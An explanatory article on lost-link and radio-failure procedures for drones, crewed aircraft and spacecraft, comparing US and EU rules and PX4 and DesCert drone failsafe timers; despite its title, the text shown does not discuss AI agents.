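# Lost-link procedures for aircraft, drones and spacecraft, and what they suggest for AI agents

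## What does it mean for a craft to lose its link?

A lost-link procedure is a set of instructions that an aircraft, drone or spacecraft stores on board and follows when it loses contact with the people who control it. Engineers and operators write the instructions beforehand because nobody can send new ones once contact is lost. A small drone may fly back to its take-off point, an uncrewed cargo aircraft may continue to an airport and land, and a space probe may switch off its instruments and wait for a signal from Earth. Pilots of crewed aircraft follow similar, older rules when their radio stops working.

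An uncrewed aircraft's link is its command and control link, or C2 link, the radio connection through which a remote pilot sends commands and receives data. The international standard for these links is *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. It became applicable on 26 November 2026, although ICAO's Air Navigation Commission wants to postpone the companion rules on operating such aircraft to 2030, according to Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*. The standard distinguishes a lost link from an interruption, which is any temporary period when the link is unavailable, broken up, too slow or too corrupted to rely on. An interruption becomes a lost link when it lasts longer than a set period, the "lost C2 Link decision time", and the remote pilot can no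 longer manage the flight safely and promptly.

A link can count as lost while some signal still gets through. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a 2024 NASA study by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, compares the process to a phone call on a train that enters a tunnel. Scraps of speech still get through after conversation has become impossible, and the call drops some time later. ICAO's test is whether the pilot can still fly the aircraft with what gets through. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) glossary entry, reproduced in PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)*, covers any interruption of the control link and sets no minimum duration.

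### What travels over the link

The uplink carries commands to the craft, and the downlink returns its position, its condition and often a camera picture. ICAO ranks the messages that share the link. Flight control comes first, then urgent messages from the equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft, then conversations with air traffic control. Routine data comes near the end. A remote pilot may talk to controllers over this same link, with the aircraft's radio relaying the pilot's voice. One failure can then cut the pilot off from both the aircraft and the controllers, unless the pilot has another way to reach the controllers.

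The uplink or the downlink can fail alone, and CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a reference page for pilots, counts either failure as lost link. If only the uplink fails, the pilot can still watch the aircraft and tell controllers where it is heading, but cannot change its course. If only the downlink fails, commands may still arrive, but the pilot gets nothing back from the aircraft. The aircraft still receives normally, so it has no sign of a fault unless its designers added a check that its messages are reaching the ground. If both fail, neither end has any information about the other. Because this is the worst case, Sakakeeny and colleagues plan for it and assume that the link never comes back.

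A working downlink can also mislead a pilot. Hobbs, Cardoza and Null gathered reports of 90 incidents from 23 remote pilots in small group interviews for *C2-Related Incidents Reported by UAS Pilots*. One pilot described receiving the camera view of a different aircraft, which a maintenance worker had just switched on nearby. Accounts like these come from memory, so they are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often.

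### Pilots on board, pilots on the ground, and spacecraft

When a crewed aircraft's radio fails, the pilot loses voice contact with controllers but can still see the weather, read the fuel gauges and fly the aircraft. The pilot then follows standard rules that let controllers work out where the aircraft will go next. Controllers sometimes call such an aircraft NORDO, for "no radio", a term in the FAA glossary text in 123ATC's *Lost Communications*.

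When an uncrewed aircraft loses its command and control (C2) link, it is cut off from its only pilot. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes this link as the only connection between the remote pilot and the aircraft. The autopilot can still hold the aircraft steady and follow a stored route, but no pilot can decide to go round a thunderstorm or act on a controller's instruction to turn. Someone therefore has to make any judgements the rest of the flight will need before the link fails.

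Spacecraft routinely go hours without contact. Morgan explains why in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, a paper from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds and runs many of NASA's probes. Time on the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas, is expensive, and so is staffing a control room around the clock. Distance also delays signals, which took well over an hour to reach Earth from the Cassini probe at Saturn. If a valve on Cassini had failed to close, the pressure in a tank could have reached a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived. Designers therefore equip spacecraft with fault protection, a set of onboard monitors and automatic responses, for failures that the ground could not deal with in time. Silence alone usually counts as a fault only after several days without a command.

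### What silence can mean

A craft can detect whether its receiver is picking up a usable signal, but it has to infer anything more, including whether the link is lost. Networked computers have a similar problem. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg trace a family of impossibility results to the difficulty of telling a crashed program from one that is only "very slow". A craft faces a wider version of this problem because the fault may also be on its own side.

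A craft may lose its link because of a problem with its own receiver. Morgan lists hardware failure, a spacecraft that points its antenna the wrong way, and a mistaken command from the ground that turns off the radio. Once the radio is off, the ground can't correct the mistake in the usual way, by sending another command.

A craft can lose its link when something blocks the signal's path. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed a pilot whose small aircraft was about 90 kilometres from the antenna when a mountain peak blocked the signal for about one second, and the aircraft went into its emergency mode. Another pilot, on polar flights, blamed moisture in the air for weakening the satellite signal. Interference from other transmitters can have the same effect.

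A craft can lose its link because the ground station fails. In a third account, a power company severed a line, and the station's batteries, which could last 18 minutes at most, ran out before the generators were working. The station lost its link to every aircraft it was controlling. Consoles can also freeze. A Predator B, a large surveillance aircraft, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 after its control console had locked up 16 times in four months, according to FlightGlobal's *NTSB issues recommendations to FAA on operating UAVs*. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, named the lockups as a contributing factor. It found that the probable cause was chiefly the pilot's failure to use a checklist when switching to a second console, an error that shut off the fuel.

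Or the whole chain may be sound while the controller, a person or a program, has simply stopped issuing commands.

These cases call for different remedies. Climbing may restore a signal that a mountain blocks, and switching to a spare receiver may fix a broken one, but no manoeuvre can restore power to a ground station. Since the silence is the same in each case, designers have to choose in advance which explanation the craft will act on. Morgan writes that at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the working assumption when the countdown for missing commands runs out is a failure on board. That is the explanation the spacecraft can do something about. Even a later investigation may not find the cause. A US Air Force Predator disappeared in September 2017, about 16 hours into its mission, after its satellite link failed. Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident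 Report Finds* (2019) reports the official finding that the crew could not re-establish the link for "unknown reasons".

### Heartbeats and timeouts

A heartbeat is a short message that a system sends at regular intervals to show that it is still connected, even when it has nothing else to transmit. Heartbeats help a drone distinguish a pilot who has lost contact from one who is sending no commands because they are content to let it fly on. A timeout is the length of silence after which the receiving side treats contact as lost. MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, part of a messaging standard for drones, describes the usual practice on radio links, which is to send one heartbeat a second and presume the other side disconnected after four or five fail to arrive.

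A heartbeat shows only that the part which sends it is running. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* describes this problem in a software library for writing drone control programs. The library keeps sending heartbeats even if the program around it has frozen, so the drone cannot detect the freeze from the heartbeats. An optional setting, off by default, requires the program to keep reporting to the library that it is healthy, and stops the heartbeats if the reports stop for longer than a chosen limit. The drone can then start its failsafe, the automatic action that its operator has set in advance. There is a small risk that a healthy program will report late and interrupt the heartbeats often enough to make the drone wrongly declare the link lost.

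Working links have gaps, so any timeout shorter than the longest harmless gap will sometimes expire when nothing is wrong. A longer timeout lets more of those gaps pass, but a craft that has lost contact with its controller will carry on as before until the timeout expires, perhaps towards bad weather or other traffic.

Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which $\Diamond \mathcal{P}$ Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, measured the trade-off between detecting crashes quickly and avoiding false alarms on networked computers. Three machines sent heartbeats to a fourth, a hundred times a second, for 24 hours. The researchers replayed the recording to ten detection methods, suppressing some of the messages to imitate crashes. When a method had to detect a crash within 50 milliseconds on average, the lowest false-alarm rate that any of them achieved was 0.064. With two seconds allowed, it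 was 0.00049, about 130 times lower. If these are rates per second, as the other figures suggest, that is one false alarm every 16 seconds in the first case and one every 34 minutes in the second. Even a timeout of three and a half minutes would have caused a false alarm in another recording, where a machine that had not crashed fell silent for 219.7 seconds. Drone and satellite links run at other speeds, so these numbers do not apply to them, but the trade-off should have the same shape.

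Remote pilots have experienced both errors. One told Hobbs and colleagues about flights over the pole in an aircraft that turned for home whenever 30 minutes passed without a call. The satellite connection was poor, so the aircraft repeatedly turned back, regained contact and resumed its mission, burning fuel each time. The pilot advised setting the timeout just short of the full mission length. Another crew's experience showed the risk of a long timeout. A pilot had programmed "lost link okay" for three hours, apparently so that a loss would not trigger the emergency routine while the aircraft circled. The link did fail, and the pilot who arrived for the next shift had to take responsibility for the aircraft without knowing where it was or what it was doing.

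Chandra and Toueg describe a timeout that adjusts itself. Each time a heartbeat arrives from a machine already listed as crashed, the monitor takes that machine off the list and lengthens its timeout. This suits computers that can tolerate several early false alarms. If a craft's first false alarm ends the flight, the adjustment comes too late, so designers generally have to work out a suitable timeout before departure.

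### What a craft can do when the timeout expires

The available responses are few, and many procedures chain several of them together.

- Carry on: an uncrewed cargo aircraft keeps to its planned route while controllers move other traffic out of its way.
- Hold: the Predator B's lost-link routine was meant to take it to a known, safe holding pattern until contact returned.
- Return: a small drone flies back to its stored take-off point.
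- Land: a large uncrewed aircraft follows the published approach to its destination airport and touches down there.
- Enter a safe state and wait: a spacecraft turns off non-essential equipment, takes up a safe orientation and listens for Earth.
- Terminate: a drone stops its motors or opens a parachute, the last resort when nobody can restore the link.

The FAA glossary text in 123ATC's *Lost Link Procedure* requires that last step if the link cannot be established. It is also the only response on the list that a returning signal cannot undo, so a false alarm does far more harm there than in a hold. A spacecraft can often coast in a safe state for days while it waits for the link, but an aircraft can circle only as long as its fuel or battery lasts.

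### Three aims that can pull apart

Sakakeeny and colleagues set three aims for lost-link procedures for large uncrewed aircraft: predictability, robustness and survivability. Predictability means that controllers, and pilots of nearby aircraft who may have no controller to help them, should be able to foresee what the aircraft will do. Robustness means that the procedure works in many different situations without prescribing every detail. Survivability means that the aircraft lands safely even if something unexpected happens, such as a change in the weather.

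A flight from Shreveport, Louisiana, to Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas shows how predictability and survivability can conflict. Under existing US guidance, an aircraft that loses its link before it joins a standard arrival route flies straight to the point where the published approach begins. A controller can plot that line in seconds, but from the south-east it crosses some of the busiest airspace in the country and passes directly over Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport. Because nobody can tell the aircraft to turn, its chance of landing safely depends on other aircraft keeping clear of it. A detour to the south and west avoids most of that traffic, and in NASA's simulation it halved the number of other aircraft that came too close. Controllers could plan around the detour just as well, but only if they knew beforehand that the aircraft would take it.

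## What must pilots do when their radio fails?

In 1948, ICAO published its first procedure for pilots of crewed aircraft who lose radio contact with controllers. IFATCA's *Communication Failure Policy Review* (2025), a working paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reprints the original. A pilot without a radio could stay in clear weather, land as soon as practicable, or keep strictly to the flight plan and begin descending at a time the controllers already knew. The procedure has grown much longer, but IFATCA considers its basic principles unchanged.

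The procedure for a failed radio depends on the weather and the rules the flight is using. Under visual flight rules (VFR), the pilot flies in clear weather and navigates and avoids other aircraft by sight. Under instrument flight rules (IFR), the pilot flies by instruments under a flight plan, often in cloud, and relies on controllers to keep other traffic away. Controllers do this by issuing clearances, which authorise a specific route and height. A pilot in cloud who loses the radio can't see other aircraft or receive a new clearance, so most of the detail in the rules concerns that case.

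### The American rule

Section 91.185 of the US aviation regulations (eCFR, *IFR operations*) covers radio failure on flights under instrument flight rules (IFR). If the radio fails in conditions clear enough for visual flight, or if the aircraft reaches such conditions later, the pilot must continue under visual flight rules (VFR) and land as soon as practicable. This shortens the time the aircraft flies without a radio, and until it lands the pilot can keep clear of other aircraft by sight.

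In cloud, the pilot needs a route, an altitude and a time to descend. The regulation supplies all three from information that controllers also hold. The route follows an order of precedence:

- The pilot flies the route assigned in the last clearance.
- If a controller was steering the aircraft with headings, known as vectors, the pilot flies straight from the point of failure to the fix, route or airway that the controller named when giving them. (A fix is a named point on the map.)
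- Without an assigned route, the pilot flies the one that controllers said to expect.
- Without that either, the pilot flies the route in the flight plan.

The pilot flies each segment of the route at the highest of three altitudes: the one last assigned, the minimum for instrument flight, and the one controllers said to expect. For example, if the last assigned altitude was 7,000 feet, controllers mentioned no other, and the next segment crosses hills with a minimum of 10,000 feet, the pilot climbs to 10,000 feet for that segment and then returns to 7,000 feet.

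When the pilot starts to descend depends on the clearance limit, the point where the clearance ends. Controllers sometimes clear a flight only part of the way and give a time when the pilot can expect the rest of the clearance. If an instrument approach begins at the clearance limit, the pilot starts to descend as close as possible to that time. If controllers gave no time, the pilot instead uses the estimated time of arrival, calculated from the flight time in the flight plan.

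If no approach begins at the clearance limit, the pilot leaves the limit at the expected time, or on arrival if none was given, and flies to a fix where an approach does begin. The pilot starts down as close as possible to the estimated time of arrival, so an aircraft that arrives early has to circle even if the runway is free.

The FAA's pilot guidance, *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, says the pilot should set the transponder to 7600, the code for radio failure, and try to regain contact on the previous frequency, through a flight service station or on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz. The FAA sets no order for these attempts and advises making them all at once if the aircraft can. It also reminds pilots that they may be outside radar coverage, where no controller will see the code.

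### The European rule

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/404* (2024) added a single radio-failure procedure, SERA.14083, to the European Union's common rules of the air. It has applied since 1 May 2025. The pilot must first call on the previous channel, then on another channel suited to the route, and then try to reach any air traffic unit or any other aircraft. The regulation lists data link, satellite voice and mobile phones as options. If all this fails, the pilot sets the transponder to code 7600, or sends the equivalent signal on equipment that broadcasts the aircraft's position, and follows the failure procedure.

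A VFR flight stays in clear weather, lands at the nearest suitable aerodrome and reports its arrival by the quickest means. An IFR flight goes through a longer sequence:

1. Keep the last assigned speed and level for 20 minutes, or climb to the minimum flight altitude if that is higher.
2. Then change speed and level to those in the flight plan, including any amendments sent since the pilot filed it.
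3. Follow the last acknowledged route to the navigation aid or fix that serves the destination, and hold there if early.
4. Start down at the expected approach time last acknowledged, or at the estimated time of arrival if there is none.
5. Fly the published instrument approach and land, if possible, within 30 minutes of the estimated time of arrival or the acknowledged approach time, whichever is later.

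Where controllers are watching the flight by radar or similar means, the 20 minutes start when the pilot sets the code. Elsewhere, they start when the aircraft misses its first required report. An aircraft flying headings assigned by a controller continues to the limit the controller gave and then rejoins its route. If the controller gave no limit, it rejoins no later than the next significant point. Some standard departure and arrival charts print their own radio-failure procedure, which replaces the sequence above.

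An IFR pilot who comes out into clear weather may either continue on instruments or stay in clear weather, set code 7601 and land at the nearest suitable aerodrome. The American rule does not include this choice.

On two of these points, *Changes to SERA* (Franklin, 2025), a summary for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), adds conditions that are not in the regulation. It limits the 20 minutes to failures outside controlled airspace, and it tells crews who reach clear weather that they must land as soon as possible. A pilot who followed the summary inside controlled airspace could change level up to 20 minutes before controllers expected it.

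### One flight under both rules

Suppose an aircraft takes off at 10:00 and flies in cloud the whole way. Its flight plan gives a cruising altitude of 24,000 feet and a flight time of two hours, so it should arrive at 12:00. The pilot is cleared along the full route to fix D, where the approach to the destination begins. The controller has assigned 12,000 feet and told the pilot to expect 20,000 feet after fix B. The minimum altitude is 9,000 feet throughout.

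The radio fails at 10:20. The pilot tries other frequencies, then sets the transponder to code 7600 at 10:23. The aircraft is within the controllers' radar coverage. No departure or arrival chart on this route has its own radio-failure procedure.

| Time | American rule | European rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10:23 | Stays at 12,000 feet | Stays at 12,000 feet; the 20 minutes begin |
| 10:35, passes B | Climbs to 20,000 feet, the altitude to expect | Stays at 12,000 feet |
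| 10:43 | Stays at 20,000 feet | Climbs to 24,000 feet, the altitude in the flight plan |
| 11:50, reaches D | Holds | Holds |
| 12:00 | Starts the approach | Starts the approach |
| 12:30 | No deadline | Should have landed, if possible |

The two versions of the flight follow the same route and start the approach at the same minute, but they are 4,000 feet apart for more than an hour. The American rule doesn't use the altitude in the flight plan, and the European rule doesn't use the altitude the controller said to expect. Either version is safe if the pilot and the controllers use the same rule.

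Suppose the controller had given 12:15 as the time for the onward clearance or the approach before the radio failed. The pilot would hold at D until 12:15 under both rules, and the European landing time would move to 12:45. If the cloud instead cleared at 11:10 near a suitable airport, the American rule would require the pilot to continue visually and land as soon as practicable. The European rule would let the pilot either land there under code 7601 or carry on to D.

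### Why controllers need the pilot to follow the rule

Paragraph (d) of SERA.14083 requires controllers to assume that an aircraft with a failed radio is following the procedure. The FAA likewise provides its service on the assumption that the pilot is following section 91.185. Controllers can't ask what the pilot intends, so they work out where the aircraft should be at each moment and keep other traffic away from that path. The pilot can't hear the controllers and has to trust that they are doing this.

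A pilot who improvises a better route can therefore make the flight more dangerous. In the European version of the example, suppose the pilot meets rough air at 11:00 and descends from 24,000 to 18,000 feet. The controllers, who expect the aircraft at 24,000 feet, may have just sent another flight through 18,000. Even the permitted change to visual flight causes similar trouble. IFATCA points out that controllers who don't know about the change will keep steering other aircraft around the wrong path, which may bring those aircraft closer to the silent one.

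Controllers rely on the premise only after checking whether the radio has failed completely. As with a drone's uplink and downlink, the aircraft's receiver may still work when its transmitter does not. To check, the controller asks the pilot to make a specified manoeuvre, change the transponder code or press the button that highlights the aircraft on the radar screen, according to EASA's *Regular update of the SERA regulatory framework* (2022), the proposal behind the European rule. If the aircraft responds, the controller keeps giving instructions and the pilot acknowledges them in the same way.

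If the aircraft does not respond, the controller asks other units and nearby aircraft to relay messages, and tells the airline. The European regulation generally bars controllers from transmitting new clearances "blind", meaning without knowing whether the pilot can hear them. It gives no reason, but a controller who did this would not know whether the aircraft was following the old clearance or the new one, and would have to keep other traffic clear of both paths. Controllers may still broadcast information, such as where the pilot could descend through cloud away from busy traffic.

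The 30-minute landing window limits how long everyone else has to wait. An airport may suspend normal operations for an aircraft that controllers cannot contact. Under EASA's proposed guidance, if the aircraft has neither landed nor reported half an hour after the latest of its expected times, controllers pass on what they know to the other operators and pilots concerned, who then decide whether to resume normal operations.

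US law (section 91.3(b)) allows a pilot to depart from the flight rules as far as an emergency requires, and the FAA leaves it to the pilot to judge whether a radio failure is an emergency. It may not be one on an otherwise normal flight, but it may well be if ice is building on the wings, and the pilot could then descend to warmer air without waiting for the time in the rule. The FAA accepts that it is "virtually impossible" to write regulations for every situation and expects pilots to use good judgment in those it has not covered. Pilots need this freedom, but a pilot who uses it has no radio with which to tell anyone, so controllers will learn of the change only if they can see the aircraft move.

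### From seven minutes to twenty

Before 2025, the usual interval in Europe was seven minutes for aircraft under surveillance and 20 minutes where controllers had no radar. EASA proposed 20 minutes for both, mainly to simplify the procedure. A single figure suits pilots because, as IFATCA noted in an earlier study, crews are unlikely to know whether controllers are watching them on radar.

EASA also argued that one of the main reasons for the shorter interval no longer applied. Europe had reduced the vertical spacing between aircraft at high altitude from 2,000 feet to 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that stayed at a level from the old system for 20 minutes would have caused major disruption where the old and new systems met. The organisations EASA consulted raised no problem with using 20 minutes everywhere.

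The longer interval gives controllers more time to notice the failure. IFATCA explains that pilots and controllers exchange messages only now and then, so in a large sector many minutes can pass before a controller calls the aircraft and gets no answer. It recommends that every procedure include a minimum period in which the aircraft keeps to its clearance. The drawback is that the aircraft occupies its last assigned level for longer. A jet at 830 km/h covers about 97 kilometres in seven minutes and about 280 in twenty.

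Britain kept its own procedure, and *Radio Communication Failure Procedures* (2025), a safety notice from its aviation regulator, the UK CAA, lists three differences from the European rule. The British interval is still seven minutes, so the pilot in the example would start to climb at 10:30 instead of 10:43. Under the British procedure, a flight that a controller has put on headings without giving a limit follows them for three minutes, then takes the most direct way back to its planned route. Britain also does not use code 7601, so if a crew sets it by mistake, the aircraft's label will not flash on the controller's screen.

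The CAA warned its controllers that foreign crews might follow the European procedure in British airspace, although it judged existing guidance enough to prevent any added risk. According to IFATCA, Britain expects IFR flights on established air routes to follow the procedure for cloud even in clear weather. An American pilot in the same position must land as soon as practicable, and a pilot in the EU may do either.

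The UK CAA withdrew the notice on 21 April 2026 without giving a reason. The notice only described the British procedure, which is in a separate publication, so its withdrawal is not evidence that Britain has moved to 20 minutes.

Code 7601 also caused difficulties inside the EU. Pilots wanted it as a way to show that they had chosen to continue visually. But EASA acknowledged that controllers' computers recognised only 7600 as a radio failure. On a system without an update, an aircraft that switched to 7601 would lose its connection to its flight plan and appear on the screen as raw radar data. EASA thought the situation very unlikely to arise, and suggested that controllers could restore the connection by hand until their systems were ready. ICAO has considered codes 7602 to 7604 for other manoeuvres, but countries have not agreed to use them. (Uncrewed aircraft with a lost link are due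 to have a code of their own, 7400.)

A worldwide revision of the radio-failure procedures has been repeatedly delayed. In 2022, EASA expected new ICAO rules in November 2025, and by March 2025 the UK CAA expected them in November 2028. The proposals that reached ICAO's Air Navigation Commission later in 2025 gave a date of November 2030. According to IFATCA's *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2026), commissioners questioned some of the procedures, ICAO's staff found that the expert panels had not coordinated properly, particularly with the flight operations panel, and ICAO withdrew the proposals until the panels had done so.

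The idea under discussion was to let pilots return to the departure airport soon after take-off, or divert to an alternate airport named in the flight plan. Pilots' organisations have asked for these options for years. IFATCA is wary because each extra option is another path that controllers may have to keep clear.

### How often contact is lost, and what follows

Loss of communication made up 4% of air traffic reports from 2018 to 2022 in EVAIR, a voluntary reporting scheme run by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. The events came from 94 locations in 50 states. Departures from an assigned level also made up 4% of reports, and confusion between similar call signs made up 9.2%. These are shares of reports, so they don't show how often each problem occurs per flight.

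The trend is uncertain too. EVAIR recorded a higher rate of lost contact in 2022 than in 2019, the busiest year of the period, and suggested that two quiet pandemic years might have made crews and controllers more relaxed. The airline association IATA recorded a fall in Europe between 2021 and 2022, while EVAIR recorded a rise. EVAIR suggested they may differ because some airlines with good reporting habits are not IATA members.

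Many of these events do not involve a broken radio. *Prolonged Loss of Communication*, an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, attributes some to technical faults and others to how crews handle their equipment. One technical fault was the "sleeping receiver", which airlines were reporting by 1998. The receiver fell silent until the pilot pressed the button to transmit. Investigators traced at least some cases to how certain receivers reacted to British ground transmitters, and the receivers involved were then modified or replaced. A crew that has a sleeping receiver or has tuned to the wrong frequency may believe that nobody is calling. It will not set code 7600 or start the procedure until it notices that it has lost contact.

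That kind of silence can look like a hijacking to controllers. According to the SKYbrary article, authorities have often treated silence of more than a few minutes as a possible security threat since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some countries send fighter aircraft to intercept the flight. EVAIR recorded more interceptions during the cruise than in any other phase of flight, and most reports of lost contact also come from the cruise.

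A pilot who follows the procedure may still be intercepted. A long-haul pilot in cloud has to continue to the destination, which may mean crossing several borders or flying near a conflict without speaking to anyone. IFATCA describes alternatives that are also unattractive, such as trying to stay in clear weather and land at an unfamiliar airport, or departing from the procedure. IFATCA also reports, citing the international pilots' federation, that authorities have sought fines or part of the cost of an interception from airlines and even individual pilots. It argues that such threats could discourage crews from admitting a failure and responding to it.

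There appears to be no published study of how often pilots follow the radio-failure procedure, so the premise in SERA.14083(d) rests on law and training rather than a measured rate of compliance. IFATCA, which represents air traffic controllers, argues that a busy crew may overlook local variations, such as Hong Kong's extra steps for choosing and flying an arrival route. This is plausible, but IFATCA gives no figures.

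### When the ground side fails

On 28 April 2025, a failure on the ground cut off both radar and radio for about 90 seconds for the controllers in Philadelphia who guide traffic in and out of Newark airport, near New York. AIN's *Newark ATC failure prompted controller trauma leave* (2025) quotes their union's statement that they were "unable to see, hear, or talk to" the aircraft under their control. Several controllers went on trauma leave, which left the facility short of staff during a week of delays.

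The radar data came from another facility, on Long Island. An FAA official later told a Senate panel that the main data line had failed and the backup had not taken over as designed, according to Bloomberg's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025). A second outage of about 90 seconds followed shortly before 4 a.m. on 9 May. In *Air traffic controllers lose radar and radio contact with planes*, Muntean quotes a controller who could still tell a FedEx crew that the screens had gone black again and that controllers were handing the flight off.

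The radio-failure procedures offer little help in the first 90 seconds of such an outage. A pilot who called and got no answer would probably still be trying other frequencies when contact returned. The Philadelphia controllers would not have seen code 7600, because their screens were dark. If an aircraft follows the procedure, controllers can in principle work out its position without radar, using the flight plan and the clock, as they had to in 1948. But they need time and a settled route for each aircraft, and near a busy airport they often have neither.

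The procedures also assume that only one aircraft has gone silent, as EASA made explicit in its proposed guidance. When a failure affects many aircraft at once, EASA considers it safest for each to keep to the last clearance its pilot received and acknowledged. This works well for aircraft cruising along known routes at different levels. It is harder near an airport, where a controller spaces arrivals with a series of turns and each heading is safe only until the next turn is due. An aircraft flying at 460 km/h that misses its turn travels nearly 12 kilometres in 90 seconds.

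## How does a small drone detect a lost link, and what does it do next?

A small drone usually has two links to the ground. A hand controller sends the positions of the pilot's control sticks, and a ground station, typically a laptop or tablet, exchanges heartbeats, route changes and status reports with the drone. Either link can fail while the other still works, so the autopilot (the onboard software that flies the drone) monitors each separately. PX4 is a useful autopilot to study because it is open source and its developers publish its settings.

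### Two links, two timers

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a manual-control timer that runs from the last stick position the drone received. The drone keeps flying on that stick position until the timer expires, so the developers advise a short timeout. With a half-second timeout, a drone flying at 72 km/h when the link fails travels another 10 metres before it reacts. Skydio, a US drone manufacturer, lists a half-second timeout in its *Supported MAVLink Parameters*. Users could read that value but not change it, and Skydio has since replaced the setting with another.

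The ground-station timer can be longer than the timer for stick control. A drone on a planned route has its next waypoints in memory, so losing contact for a few seconds does no immediate harm, but a drone under stick control has only the last stick position to follow.

One failure can start both timers. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, which covers an older release, describes a pilot who steers with a joystick plugged into the ground-station computer. The stick positions travel over the ground-station link, so a break in that link also cuts off manual control. PX4 has a third timer for "offboard" control, in which a separate computer steers the drone directly.

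The manual-control timer is useful only if the autopilot can detect that the signal has stopped. PX4's developers warn that both the autopilot and the radio receiver may need extra configuration for this. If the receiver kept reporting the last stick position after losing the signal, the autopilot would treat the link as healthy and never start the failsafe.

### What happens when a timer expires

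Most PX4 failsafes begin with a hold, during which a multicopter (a drone that hovers on several rotors) stays where it is and a fixed-wing drone circles. The hold gives the pilot time to notice the problem and take over. To take over, the pilot has to switch flight mode, because moving the sticks is not enough. The operator sets how long the hold lasts, and can lengthen it for long-range flights, where the link often drops briefly, or set it to zero so that the drone skips the hold and acts at once.

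When the delay ends, the drone carries out the action that the operator chose for that failure. PX4 ranks the possible actions by severity, from mildest to most severe:

1. Do nothing.
2. Send a warning to the ground station.
3. Hold.
4. Return to the home position.
5. Land at the current position.
6. Disarm, which stops the motors immediately.
7. Terminate the flight, which turns off all the controllers and can release a parachute.

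If two failsafes trigger together, the drone takes the more severe action. Suppose an operator chooses return for a lost hand controller and land for a lost ground station. If both links fail, the drone lands. (The developers give this same example but name GPS as one of the two failures, apparently a slip for GCS, the ground control station.)

The rule always selects an action, but the more severe action is not always safer. With these settings, a drone that loses both links over a lake will land in the water, even though it could have flown home. An operator who chooses landing as the response to losing one link also chooses it for many failures that affect both. PX4's developers provide a simulator where operators can try combinations of failures before they fly.

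### When the drone can ignore a lost link

Operators can exempt certain flight modes from the failsafe. When manual control was lost, the older PX4 release allowed exemptions for hold mode, offboard mode and mission mode, in which the drone follows a stored route. The drone does not need the pilot's sticks in any of these modes, so losing manual control need not end the flight. The current version has a separate list of exemptions for loss of the ground-station link. The older documentation does not include this list.

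Operators have to consider the two lists together. If mission mode is exempt only from the manual-control failsafe, losing the ground station link can still interrupt the mission. If it is exempt from both, the drone will fly its whole route out of contact unless another failsafe, such as the one for low battery, intervenes. A survey crew whose route passes behind a hill may want this. But an operator who adds the exemptions to get rid of nuisance alarms also allows the drone to keep flying with no one in control.

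PX4 also has an option for operators who fly several drones from one ground station and expect to leave some of them without manual control. If a pilot is flying a drone by hand and the signal stops, the drone switches to hold mode without declaring a failsafe or raising an alarm. In automatic modes, it ignores the loss. If it cannot hold because it has no valid position estimate, the normal failsafe takes over with a more severe action.

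### From the last heartbeat to landing

*DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) presents different rules for drones that run ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot. The project, funded by the US military's research agency, DARPA, aimed to make safety-critical software easier to certify. Its failsafe module, which can run on a second onboard computer, monitors the flight and signals ArduPilot when to change flight mode.

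The DesCert module treats the ground link as lost after three seconds without a heartbeat. The drone then flies to a rally point, a safe place that the operator chose before the flight, and hovers there for five seconds while it tries to reconnect. If it can't reconnect, it returns to its launch point and ends the mission.

To compare the two designs, suppose a multicopter is following a planned route at 10 metres per second when it permanently loses its ground link. It is 60 metres up, which is also its return height, and 600 metres from home. The nearest rally point is 300 metres from the drone and 400 metres from home. The PX4 operator has chosen a ten-second timeout, a five-second hold and a return followed by an immediate landing. Under either design, the drone descends at 1.5 metres per second. The example ignores the small distance it covers along the route before it reacts.

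| Seconds since the last heartbeat | PX4 with these settings | DesCert rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows its route | Follows its route |
| 3 | Follows its route | Declares the link lost and turns towards the rally point |
| 10 | Timeout expires; stops and hovers | Flies towards the rally point |
| 15 | Hold ends; turns for home | Flies towards the rally point |
| 33 | Flies home | Reaches the rally point and tries to reconnect |
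| 38 | Flies home | Gives up and turns for home |
| 75 | Arrives over home and descends | Flies home |
| 78 | Descends | Arrives over home and descends |
| 115 | Lands | Descends |
| 118 | On the ground | Lands |

The drones land three seconds apart, but they would respond quite differently to a short interruption. If the heartbeats resumed after four seconds, the PX4 drone would not have reacted. If they resumed after 12 seconds, it would still be hovering and would not yet have turned for home. The DesCert drone has a three-second timeout, shorter than is usual for MAVLink, so it would already have left its route by four seconds. Under the published rules, it checks for a restored link only once it reaches the rally point.

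The detour in the DesCert design may restore the link. Shankar and colleagues suggest placing rally points within sight of the ground station, so a drone that lost its signal behind a hill may regain it by flying to one. They also assign a rally point to each part of the route in advance, so the drone doesn't need to search for a suitable place after the failure.

When a drone reconnects, it resumes its mission, but the module counts the loss. After three losses, the module classes the link as unreliable and the drone returns to its launch point. Hobbs and colleagues heard about polar flights that repeatedly turned back, and a limit like this would have stopped the repetition.

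When several failures happen at once, PX4 compares the actions that the operator chose, while the DesCert module ranks the failures themselves. A low battery comes first, then lost satellite navigation, then leaving the permitted flight area, and finally a lost link. This order makes sense because a drone can still fly safely for a while without a link, but not with an empty battery.

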